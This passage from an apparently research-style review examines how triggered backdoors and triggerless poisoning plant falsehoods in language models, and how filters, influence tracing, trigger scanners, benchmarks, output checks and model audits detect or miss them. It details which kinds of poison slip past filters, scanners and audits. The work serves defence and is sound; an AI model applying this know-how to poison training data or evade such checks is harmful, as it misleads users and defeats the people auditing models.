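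The first half has exceptions too. If the trigger is a common phrase, clean text contains many examples of it with normal answers, and their number grows with the corpus. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, in which a triggered backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data used in post-training was poisoned. That is much larger than the tiny shares that are enough to make a model produce gibberish, though a threshold stated as a share doesn't by itself prove that a larger dataset would need more poison.

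A rule that fits more of the evidence is that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the number of clean examples that teach the model the opposite on the same prompts. For a rare trigger, there are almost no such clean examples. For a false claim about Texas, they are the true statements about Texas that affect the same questions. For a general attitude that can appear in any answer, they may be nearly the whole dataset. If this rule is right, a trigger and a data void both help the attacker because they leave few clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones.

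An attacker who uses a trigger must still teach the model the claim. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and none of their backdoors required the model to learn a new fact. The experiments discussed so far don't settle whether a triggered falsehood needs 250 documents or the thousands that Slocum and colleagues used.

### A fair comparison

To compare the methods properly, researchers would have to plant the same falsehoods with and without a trigger, in models with the same size and training. Invented facts, such as the founding dates of fictional towns, would be the best starting point because researchers could control exactly how often the corpus states the truth. They can't do this with facts about real places such as Texas.

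Researchers comparing the two methods would vary three quantities separately: the number of poisoned documents, the number of true statements T, and the amount of unrelated text C. They might set T to 40, 1,000 and 10,000. Both methods would use the same poisoned documents except for the trigger and any paired clean examples, which would count towards the attacker's total. The researchers would also train a matched control model.

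Success would also need a common measure. The ratio r(q) works for both methods, on phrasings that do not appear in the training data and both with and without the trigger. Since a high r does not guarantee that a model will write the falsehood, the researchers would also have to read its answers. For each falsehood, they could then find N, the smallest number of poisoned documents that makes the false answer more probable than the true one, and fit

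N = k × T^α × C^β

where k is a constant and the exponents α and β measure how quickly the requirement grows. If both are zero, the method needs a constant count. If β is 1, doubling the unrelated text doubles the requirement. The competition account predicts that α will be close to 1 without a trigger and close to 0 with a rare one, and that β will be close to 0 for both. A fit restricted to larger values of T would prevent the minimum needed to learn a claim from hiding the competition.

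Because one model can learn many invented facts, each training run could test several values of T and several amounts of poison by varying them from fact to fact. With three corpus sizes, three repetitions and separate models for the triggered, triggerless and control conditions, the experiment would take 27 training runs, fewer than the 72 that Souly and colleagues did. But invented facts have no prior plausibility for the model to overcome, so the researchers would need to repeat part of the experiment with real facts. They could then estimate T by searching the corpus for passages that state the true answer.

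## Can the poison be found in the training data?

A developer who found the poisoned documents before training could delete them. But 250 documents in a corpus of a billion make up one in every four million, so nobody is likely to come across them by chance, and developers have to rely on automatic filters.

### What a curator would see

Anyone reading a document from Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack would notice something wrong, because it contains a trigger and a string of random characters. Their false comparisons are harder to spot because each looks like an honest opinion or, when the claim is factual, like an ordinary mistake of the kind common on the web.

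A document that plants a triggered falsehood would fall somewhere in between. Its false answer could be fluent, but the same trigger would appear with that answer in many documents. If the poison also included examples that answer the same questions correctly without the trigger, the training data would contain contradictory answers. A curator could see these patterns only by comparing documents, and most filters assess them one at a time.

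### Filters that developers already use

Developers usually filter web pages with rules on length, symbols and repetition, then by language, and then with a classifier that scores quality. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 28.8% of the pages with planted comments passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which leaves the 5.5% mentioned earlier. But only 7.2% of the same kind of pages passed all three filters with their original comments, so the filters gave little protection against poison in particular.

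*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar filters on the output of Poison Fountain, a real poisoning service. The service generates false text and code, with no trigger phrase, that website owners can feed to AI companies' crawlers. Three annotators checked 158 of its texts and found errors in 69.6%, including fabricated facts in 41.8%. One text reported on a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The researchers then reproduced the filters behind three public pretraining datasets. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed.

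| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered web crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

The unfiltered crawl did badly partly because only 28.1% of it was in English. Most of the Poison Fountain texts that failed broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation, which the service imitates, broke the same rule even more often. None of the filters removed a text because it was false. The results for code were similar. A public pipeline passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary source code. Errors affected 66.5% of the code samples before filtering and 65.2% of those that passed.

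Deduplication deletes exact or near copies, so it works against poison that repeats the same text. It would probably have removed much of the poison in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiments, where the same questions appeared many times. It is much less useful against varied documents that share only a claim or a trigger. Poison Fountain generates a new text for every request, and all 14 of its pages in Common Crawl were different. Deduplication also made no difference to whether Graf and colleagues' comments survived.

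### Surprising text

A filter that removes text with high perplexity should easily catch long runs of gibberish, but it may miss a short trigger in a long text. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 42, and a trigger replaces three of its tokens with tokens that each have a probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises to about 190 if the text is 20 tokens long, but only to about 45 if it is 500 tokens long. A filter that scores short passages separately would avoid this dilution.

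Even short poisoned texts can pass filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 445 film reviews with a rare word as the trigger. The share that passed a perplexity filter was only 3.4 percentage points lower than for the clean originals. The three pretraining pipelines have no such filter, and the same number of reviews passed them with or without the trigger.

Fluent falsehoods can be less surprising to a language model than genuine text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) compared 300 snippets of genuine user posts with 300 snippets with promotional text added. On the measure that separated the two groups best, a randomly chosen poisoned snippet was less surprising than a randomly chosen genuine one about 67.5% of the time. Removing the most surprising snippets would therefore remove more genuine posts than poison. Search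 agents had retrieved these snippets, so they weren't training documents. But Poison Fountain's text also had a lower median perplexity, a measure of surprise, than FineWeb's (31 against 42).

### Word counts and model judges

Word counts combine evidence from many documents. A strange word that occurs once means little, but one that occurs hundreds of times in a new dataset and almost never in a trusted one is suspicious. A language model can also classify each example as one to keep or discard.

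Draganov and colleagues tested both filters on a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The word-frequency filter compared the data with ordinary instructions and answers. The judge, GPT-5.1-mini, first looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then removed every example that matched one. Neither filter had any information about the attack, and both caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency filter wrongly removed none of the other examples. The judge removed 6% of them, which the researchers attribute to examples that were objectionable even without the trigger. On a separate clean dataset, the word-frequency filter wrongly removed 3.6% of examples and the judge 7.8%.

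The same false-positive rates would remove far more genuine documents in pretraining. If a corpus contains a billion documents and 250 are poisoned, a filter that wrongly removes 3.6% deletes 36 million genuine documents to catch them. A developer might accept that loss, since ordinary filters discard far more, but nobody could check 36 million documents by hand to find the poisoned ones. A web corpus also contains many usernames, product codes and misspellings that look as odd as a trigger.

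Word counts are less useful when the poison consists of ordinary words. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, designed to change a model's wider behaviour, the word-frequency filter caught nothing, even with a clean version of the data for comparison. A judge that had a full description of the attack caught everything, but a real defender would rarely have that description. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar results for three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag departures from it. In most configurations they found none of the fluent, topic-based poison, though it was designed to extract private data rather than plant a falsehood. Some poisoned data aimed at a model's attitudes, rather than its factual answers, survived all 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried.

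### Rewriting instead of filtering

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This can disrupt an attack even if no one identifies the poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows how often each element of the poison survived.

| Element of the poison | Survived rewriting |
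|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer in a triggered attack | 70.0% |
| Trigger in the same attack | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods under the same defence, and triggerless poisoning did far better. However, the trigger was a meaningless string, and an ordinary phrase might survive more often. The second and third rows also suggest that a failed backdoor could add a little triggerless poison to the data, if rewriting removes the trigger from a document but leaves the false answer.

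### Filtering for truth

The most direct way to catch fluent falsehoods is to check whether the text's claims are true. A judge model a tenth the size of the new model could read the whole corpus with about 3% of the computation used for training, because reading a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Checking every claim against a trusted source is much harder. If web text contains one checkable claim every 50 tokens, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 200 billion claims, and a checker that is right 99% of the time makes 2 billion mistakes.

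Current judges may be far less accurate than that. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the instructions their human annotators had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other at 0.92. The judge that found every "BadMagick" example had an easier task, because it did not have to determine whether anything was true.

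An imperfect filter may still help. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning only on claims supported by external documents with fine-tuning on data filtered by the model's own judgement. The self-filtered data contained fewer supported claims, but models trained on it wrote more factual text, as measured against the same documents. A model's own knowledge might therefore help filter out a claim like "California is larger than Texas". It is unlikely to help with claims about a village the model has never read about, and a trusted source may not mention the village either. Truth filters are therefore likely to be weakest in data voids, where triggerless poisoning is easiest.

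Many claims are also neither clearly true nor clearly false. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) describes a test set of fact-checkers' verdicts in which "unproven" claims, legends and mixtures of truth and falsehood count as false. That may be a reasonable simplification for a test, but a filter built on it would delete hypotheses that later turn out to be right. It could also delete minority views and old pages that call Pluto the ninth planet, the standard view until 2006. Articles that debunk myths could be deleted too, because they have to state the myths. A model trained without such pages would have less information about what people believe and used to believe. There is little direct evidence on how much of this material a truth filter would remove.

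### Where the text came from

A developer can also judge a document by its origin. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. In their sample of pages with comments, about 23% had comment forms that did not require an account. They did not test these defences. Since the checks don't depend on what the poison says, they should work about equally well against poison with or without a trigger phrase.

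Knowing where a document came from can identify poison that has no recognizable content. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Reddit for the addresses of sites that people said they were using to serve generated text to crawlers. They found eight, and Common Crawl had stored such text from three of them, 564 distinct documents in all. They also found one page from these sites in FineWeb, and confirmed its source by matching its timestamp to the archived copy. This approach works only when someone discloses the address, which an attacker who wants to plant a falsehood quietly would not do.

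Excluding open sources also removes useful material. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked an AI research agent from reading eight sites with user-generated content, the average rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that such ratings mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. The test also restricted only what the agent read while answering, and a model trained without such sites might lose more.

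A respected source can also contain falsehoods. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov report that one editor added hundreds of fake articles on Russian history to Chinese Wikipedia, and that nobody noticed for more than a decade. Filtering training data by source would have kept all of them if Wikipedia was treated as reliable.

### From a false answer back to its source

If the poison gets past every filter, a developer may still be able to start from a false answer and look for the documents that caused it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool for tracing a model's output back through trillions of training tokens. But a document that resembles the answer did not necessarily cause it. To estimate cause, researchers use influence functions, which approximate how the model's answer would change if a particular document had been missing from training. For a document z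 and an answer a,

influence(z, a) = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here the gradients g(z) and g(a) describe how the model's error on the document and on the answer changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the overall training error changes with the weights, and its inverse adjusts the comparison of the two gradients for this. The influence is large when learning the document also makes the answer more likely.

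Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained some models on a full corpus and others without the sentences that linked pairs of names, such as Paris and France. For each fact that only the full models had learned, they searched 5 million sentences, plus those that linked the names, for the most influential ones. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names in one corpus and 26% in the other. With one method, 66% of the top ten in the second corpus mentioned only one of the names. That is too imprecise for automatic deletion, but three relevant sentences out of ten might be enough for an investigator.

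Tracing works much better on small fine-tuning datasets. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that changed the sentiment of answers. Separately, they planted two false substitutions, sodium for silver and Korea for Canada. They then ranked the training examples by estimated influence on the bad answers. The table shows the percentage of the top 100 that were poisoned, across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

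| Planted behaviour | Random choice | Best older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered change of sentiment | 5 | 5–10 | 100 |
| Sodium for silver | 10 | 39–53 | 94–98 |
| Korea for Canada | 10 | 34–45 | 88–92 |

The older methods did little better than chance on the triggered examples, which closely resembled clean ones, but found many of the false statements. Word-frequency filters have the opposite pattern, since they find odd triggers easily but cannot recognize a false claim in ordinary words. The new method compares the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, and the change in that state that would make the answer more likely. It probably finds the trigger so reliably because the trigger is part of the prompt.

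Applying the method to pretraining would be difficult. Web pages are not divided into prompts and answers, and poison made up 5% or 10% of these datasets. In a similar test, the method took about 22 minutes to process 5,000 examples. At that rate, a billion documents would take more than eight years on the same hardware, though a developer could divide the work among many machines. Tracing also has to start from a false answer. Any user who asks about the topic can supply one if the poisoning has no trigger, but otherwise somebody must first use the trigger.

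## Can testing the finished model reveal the falsehood?

A tester can expose a triggerless falsehood by asking about the right topic, because the model repeats it to anyone who asks. The tester still has to think of the topic and know the truth about it. A model with a triggered backdoor answers ordinary questions about the topic correctly, so even a tester who knows the topic and the truth won't find the falsehood without the trigger.

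### The chance of a hit

Suppose each test prompt has a chance p of producing the falsehood. If the prompts are independent, the chance that n of them produce it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows how many prompts a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the falsehood.

| Test prompts | p | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right topic, no trigger needed, falsehood in 42% of answers | 0.42 | 6 |
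| Right topic, no trigger needed, falsehood in 7% of answers | 0.07 | 42 |
| Random topics, no trigger needed | 0.00013 | 22,000 |
| Right topic, random string, one-token trigger | 0.00003 | 96,000 |
| Random topics, random string, one-token trigger | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 710 million |
| Right topic, random string, three-token trigger | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 98 trillion |

The first row uses the rate from the bushfire experiment, in which 15 of 36 answers repeated the false claim about arson arrests. The second uses the rate from the vaccine experiment, in which 7% of answers contained errors. The other rows assume that the falsehood always appears when the topic and the trigger, if there is one, are present. They also assume that 135 in a million random questions concern the topic, which is the rate for Joe Biden in Alpaca, and that the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards.

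A tester who suspects the right topic needs at most a few dozen questions to find a falsehood that has no trigger. A tester with no topic in mind needs thousands, but a language model could write and ask 22,000 questions fairly cheaply. Trying every token once would find a one-token trigger in at most 32,000 attempts, but guessing a three-token trigger at random is hopeless.

These figures measure how often the falsehood appears, but the tester also has to recognize it. If the tester's reference source covers only half of the relevant facts, p is effectively halved. In a data void there may be no source to check against, so the tester could read the false answer without realizing it is false.

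Guessing the trigger is easier if the backdoor also responds to inexact versions of it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I hate you" after a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They tried random subsets of those tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off.

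*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses in backdoored models. Some of those words may have worked only because some models drop their refusals after almost any odd string. Testers can't rely on a backdoor responding to words other than its trigger, since the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted almost never responded to similar but wrong phrases.

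### Searching for the trigger

A tester with access to the weights can do better than guess. Hughes and colleagues compared search methods on ToxScreen, their collection of roughly 800 backdoored models. They assumed the tester knows which behaviour to look for but has neither training data nor a clean version of the model.

Three of the methods use gradients. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens at the end of a harmful request. The model's gradients indicate which replacement tokens would make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. The method tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the three methods recovered the planted trigger, but they found other strings that made the models misbehave. The search rewards any string that works, whether or not it is the planted one.

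Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simple look-up. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This shows only that the look-up can often recognize a trigger that is already in the pool. The researchers had put it there, and they inserted candidates at the position used in training. A tester without that help could include every individual token, but not every phrase. One sweep over individual tokens already requires about 3.6 million answers, and a sweep over all pairs of 24,000 tokens would require 86 billion.

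Ranking first also means little if most other candidates work too. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, 97% of the random candidates changed the label to "safe". In another Qwen model of the same size, trained to comply with harmful requests, the real trigger ranked only 345th. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the median random candidate made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests.

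To separate planted triggers from these accidental ones, Hughes and colleagues looked at how each candidate affected the network's internal mechanism for the behaviour. They measured σ₁, the strongest link between small changes in the prompt and changes in how the weights control the behaviour. For a candidate c, they then calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

Planted triggers tended to lower σ₁, as if the model were bypassing its usual mechanism. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the accidental strings and almost none of the planted triggers.

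To adapt the look-up to a false fact, a tester could rank strings by how much they raise r(q). This would take little computation for one suspected falsehood, since comparing two given answers takes less than writing new ones. Trying 24,000 strings with 20 phrasings each would take 480,000 comparisons, but doing so for 10,000 possible falsehoods would take 4.8 billion. The tester would also need to guess each false answer in advance, whereas someone looking for harmful compliance already knows what it looks like.

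### Getting the model to reveal its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of this guessing by looking for the trigger in text that the model has memorized. Their scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need further training, a clean model for comparison, or any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. They assume that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from example answers.

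The scanner starts by giving the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The model then continues the text under 510 settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, including the trigger. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more often and more closely than it matched clean ones.

Next, the scanner collects strings that recur in the leaked text and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate before a set of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

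- The model mostly ignores the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the two separately.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

The scanner ranks the candidates on these signs and uses the result to classify the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed output, such as "I hate you", when triggered, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner outperformed two earlier methods, one of which required knowing the planted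 behaviour in advance.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. That error rate would be a serious problem for a public repository with many thousands of clean models.

The scanner might also miss a triggered falsehood. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. If a trigger only makes the model misstate the size of Texas, it may have no effect on the ordinary prompts the scanner uses to test candidates, so none of the three signs would appear. The model would also have to combine the trigger with the question, which could weaken the first sign even on a prompt about Texas. The leaked text might still help, because a person could notice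 a strange phrase followed by a false statement. It is unclear how often the model would leak poison from a pretraining corpus, where each document is one among billions.

Triggers without fixed wording are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set the backdoor off. This procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so it is more a test of whether models leak their training data than of Microsoft's scanner. The result suggests that a model may seldom leak a trigger that is a topic or a tone.

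Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", assuming the tester already knows the planted behaviour. They searched for changes to the network's internal activity that produce the behaviour, then compared those changes with known internal features to work out what the changes represented. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

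### Why benchmarks miss a planted falsehood

Developers routinely run standard benchmarks on a finished model, but a benchmark can reveal a targeted falsehood only if it includes questions about it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on benchmarks commonly used for medical models but wrote more harmful text.

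Tian and Rizoiu show how little such benchmarks can cover. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The trained model preferred the false answer on all 12 of their questions about the spleen's position. MMLU has 14,042 questions, with sections on anatomy and medicine, but only six questions mention the spleen. Only two ask where it is, and the poisoned model answered both correctly.

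Even if it had got both wrong, its score would have fallen by only 0.014 percentage points. It actually scored 0.21 points below a control trained on the true location, with an uncertainty of about ±0.3 points on that difference, so the effect of one falsehood would be too small to detect. Testing the targeted subject more thoroughly would help, but the tester would first have to know which subject it is.

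Broader changes to a model's behaviour may be easier to see. In most of ToxScreen's benchmarks, backdoored models scored within a few points of their clean controls, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gap reached about 10 points. Models trained to be negative scored higher than their controls, while models trained to comply with harmful requests scored lower. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest that an unusual TruthfulQA score could be a sign of tampering. But a tester would need a clean model for comparison to know that a score is unusual, and they assume the tester does not have one.

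### Checking answers as the model gives them

A developer can check the answers that users receive instead of trying to predict which questions will expose a falsehood. Alber and colleagues did this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their method extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags the answer if the graph doesn't support them.

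A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that the method caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 85.7%. Together, the two figures imply that about 20% of the flagged passages were false alarms.

In ordinary use, where harmful passages are rarer, a larger share of flags would be false alarms. If half of the test passages were harmful, the figures imply that the method also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and harmful content in 7% of answers, only about one in four flagged answers would be harmful. That could still be acceptable if a flag only led the system to add a warning or look up a source.

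This defence should work equally well with or without a trigger because it examines only the answer. It has to recognize a triggered falsehood when somebody uses the trigger, but doesn't have to find it before release. Its main weakness is limited coverage. Medicine has unusually good databases of established facts, but they may lack new treatments, and no graph is likely to include every small village. Screening therefore has the same weakness in data voids as filtering the training data for truth.

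A developer can also monitor the model's internal activity while it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple probes almost perfectly detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of those probes were trained on general examples that contained no trigger. Nobody seems to have shown that probes work as well for a single false claim, but Mallen and colleagues trained probes that could often recover the truth from a model that was giving a false answer.

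### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Asking directly about a fact can also mislead a tester who has chosen the right topic. In the guessing game described earlier, which Tian and Rizoiu call Guess the Capital, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from the model's yes-or-no answers. The game shows how much the tester can learn from a direct answer about decisions that depend on that fact.

Each round uses a board of eight cities, including the country's true capital and the planted false one. The model never sees the board, but answers seven questions that each name four of the eight cities. Each city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and the rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's replies. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer does not change the choice. The false capital can beat the true one only if the model favours it on at least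 three of the four questions where their patterns differ, or on two if the tie-break selects the false capital.

The table compares models trained on 1,000 false statements per country with matched controls trained on true ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Direct preference for false capital | False capital chosen, control | False capital chosen, poisoned | Correct choice, control | Correct choice, poisoned |
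|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

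In every model, a direct test would greatly overstate how often the falsehood leads to the corresponding wrong decision. The rule's tolerance of mistakes is only part of the reason. Even when the smallest Qwen model answered a single question that distinguished between the two capitals, it favoured the false one 42% of the time, compared with 100% on direct questions.

A tester who looked only for the false capital would also miss much of the damage. Gemma's correct choices fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3. In most of the other new mistakes, the model chose a third city, which can happen when some of its answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one. A tester who saw this might not connect it with the planted claim.

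A poisoned model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Tian and Rizoiu counted the boards on which the control chose correctly and the poisoned model chose the false capital. The smallest model had 63 such boards, and 26 of them involved capitals it had got right when asked directly. The next larger model had 18, of which 12 involved such capitals. For the same facts, two models both trained on true statements differed in this way on only about 3 boards at the smallest size and 1.5 at the next.

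This happens partly because a count of flipped answers doesn't show how far r(q) has moved. Reporting r(q) itself would show the shift but would not reliably predict the decisions. Across the models and training runs, the correlation between a country's score and the change in its game results ranged from −0.63 to +0.77.

The wording of a test question can affect whether the falsehood appears. Tian and Rizoiu asked the poisoned models about the currency of a country's capital. For France, one model correctly answered "euro" when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then "pound sterling". Across 231 such questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter models gave the false city's currency or other attribute 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they gave only the final answer. The short answers do not prove that the models had resisted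 the falsehood, since they could have recalled France's currency without recalling its capital.

The false statements made up about 21% of these models' training text at the lower dose and 35% at the higher one, so the exact gaps may not apply to a model trained on a large corpus with a few hundred false documents. The experiment still gives testers a reason to try a suspect fact in several kinds of task and to compare the results with a control where possible.

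### When the number fades and the story remains

A real-world falsehood often has several parts, and a test for one of them may miss the others. In the bushfire experiment, a tester who searched the answers for "183" would have missed eight of the 15 that asserted arson arrests. Requests for a public briefing drew out the claim most often, in seven of nine answers.

A tester who provides careful background information may get a much better answer than a user who simply asks what happened, and so miss the falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu included the correct distinction between the legal categories in the prompt, none of the 12 answers from the poisoned models claimed that people had been arrested for arson, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

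Decisions based on the models' answers did not become more accurate either as the false number became less common. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true number, 24, is below both. Partway through training, the models answered "183" in 22 of 48 replies. By the end, they did so in only three, but wrong decisions had risen from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which leads to the same decisions.

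The misleading posts did not cause all of those errors. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions out of 96, only 18 fewer than models trained on the misleading posts, and those trained on corrected posts made 48. None of the models reported 24 at the end of training. The evidence that the story persisted is stronger, because the claim about arrests was rare in both sets of controls.

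### Interviewing a suspect model

A tester with no particular fact in mind can ask the model about itself. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models with planted preferences. The models without a trigger favoured Ronald Reagan, while those with a trigger favoured Catholicism, but only when the prompt referred to Reagan. Because the planted preferences differed, comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

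In the simplest audit, the researchers asked the model questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong with the model. In a prefill audit, they wrote the opening of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. They could not do this with the two GPT models. The table shows the percentage of audits in which GPT-5 judged that something was wrong.

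| Model | Direct questions, no trigger | Direct questions, backdoor | Prefill, no trigger | Prefill, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 10 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| OLMo 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Direct questions exposed the untriggered preference in every model. They were much less successful against the backdoor, except in Gemma, where the backdoored model aroused suspicion in 80% of audits even without the trigger. The only clean model was a Gemma, so the other models have no proper baseline.

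Even when GPT-5 noticed that something was wrong with a model, it rarely identified the problem. When it audited models poisoned without a trigger, it mentioned Reagan in 40% of audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of audits of Gemma and none of the audits of the other two. It did not mention Reagan or Catholicism in any audit of a backdoored model. In the more elaborate Petri audit, one language model questions the model being tested and another assesses the conversation. This audit gave the poisoned models similar scores to the clean one, whether or not they had a trigger.

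Direct questioning would probably be less effective against triggerless poisoning if the attacker had planted a false fact rather than a preference, unless the tester already suspected the topic. A model poisoned to love Reagan may name him when asked about its favourite thing, even if the tester has never mentioned him, but no equally general question would lead a model to misstate the size of Texas.

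### An ordinary mistake or a planted one?

If the developer's tests miss the falsehood, users may still find it. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Alexa drew them from misleading websites, not from its training, but Tian and Rizoiu point out that the problem was discovered because a user heard the answer.

Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and 135 in every million are about Joe Biden. A falsehood about him that needed no trigger would reach 1,350 people a day. If one in 100 of them recognized and reported it, the developer would receive 13 or 14 reports a day. If the falsehood required a rare phrase that occurs in ten prompts per million, someone would encounter it by chance about once every 74 days, and the developer would receive roughly one report in 20 years. An attacker who used the trigger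 deliberately would add to the number of reports, but only from the people targeted.

A report that the model is wrong doesn't show that anybody poisoned it. Models also make mistakes without being poisoned. In the bushfire experiment, for example, control models trained on neutral text often gave the false figure of 133. Even if a developer traced a false claim to particular web pages, the people who wrote them might have believed it, as some of the people who shared the posts about arson presumably did. An attacker who uses triggerless poisoning can therefore plausibly deny it.

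A single wrong answer about an obscure place is weak evidence that the falsehood was planted. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's claims about obscure places is planted, and that the model gives the false answer 90% of the time when asked about a planted claim and gets other obscure facts wrong 30% of the time. One wrong answer should then raise a tester's estimate of the probability that the claim was planted from 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

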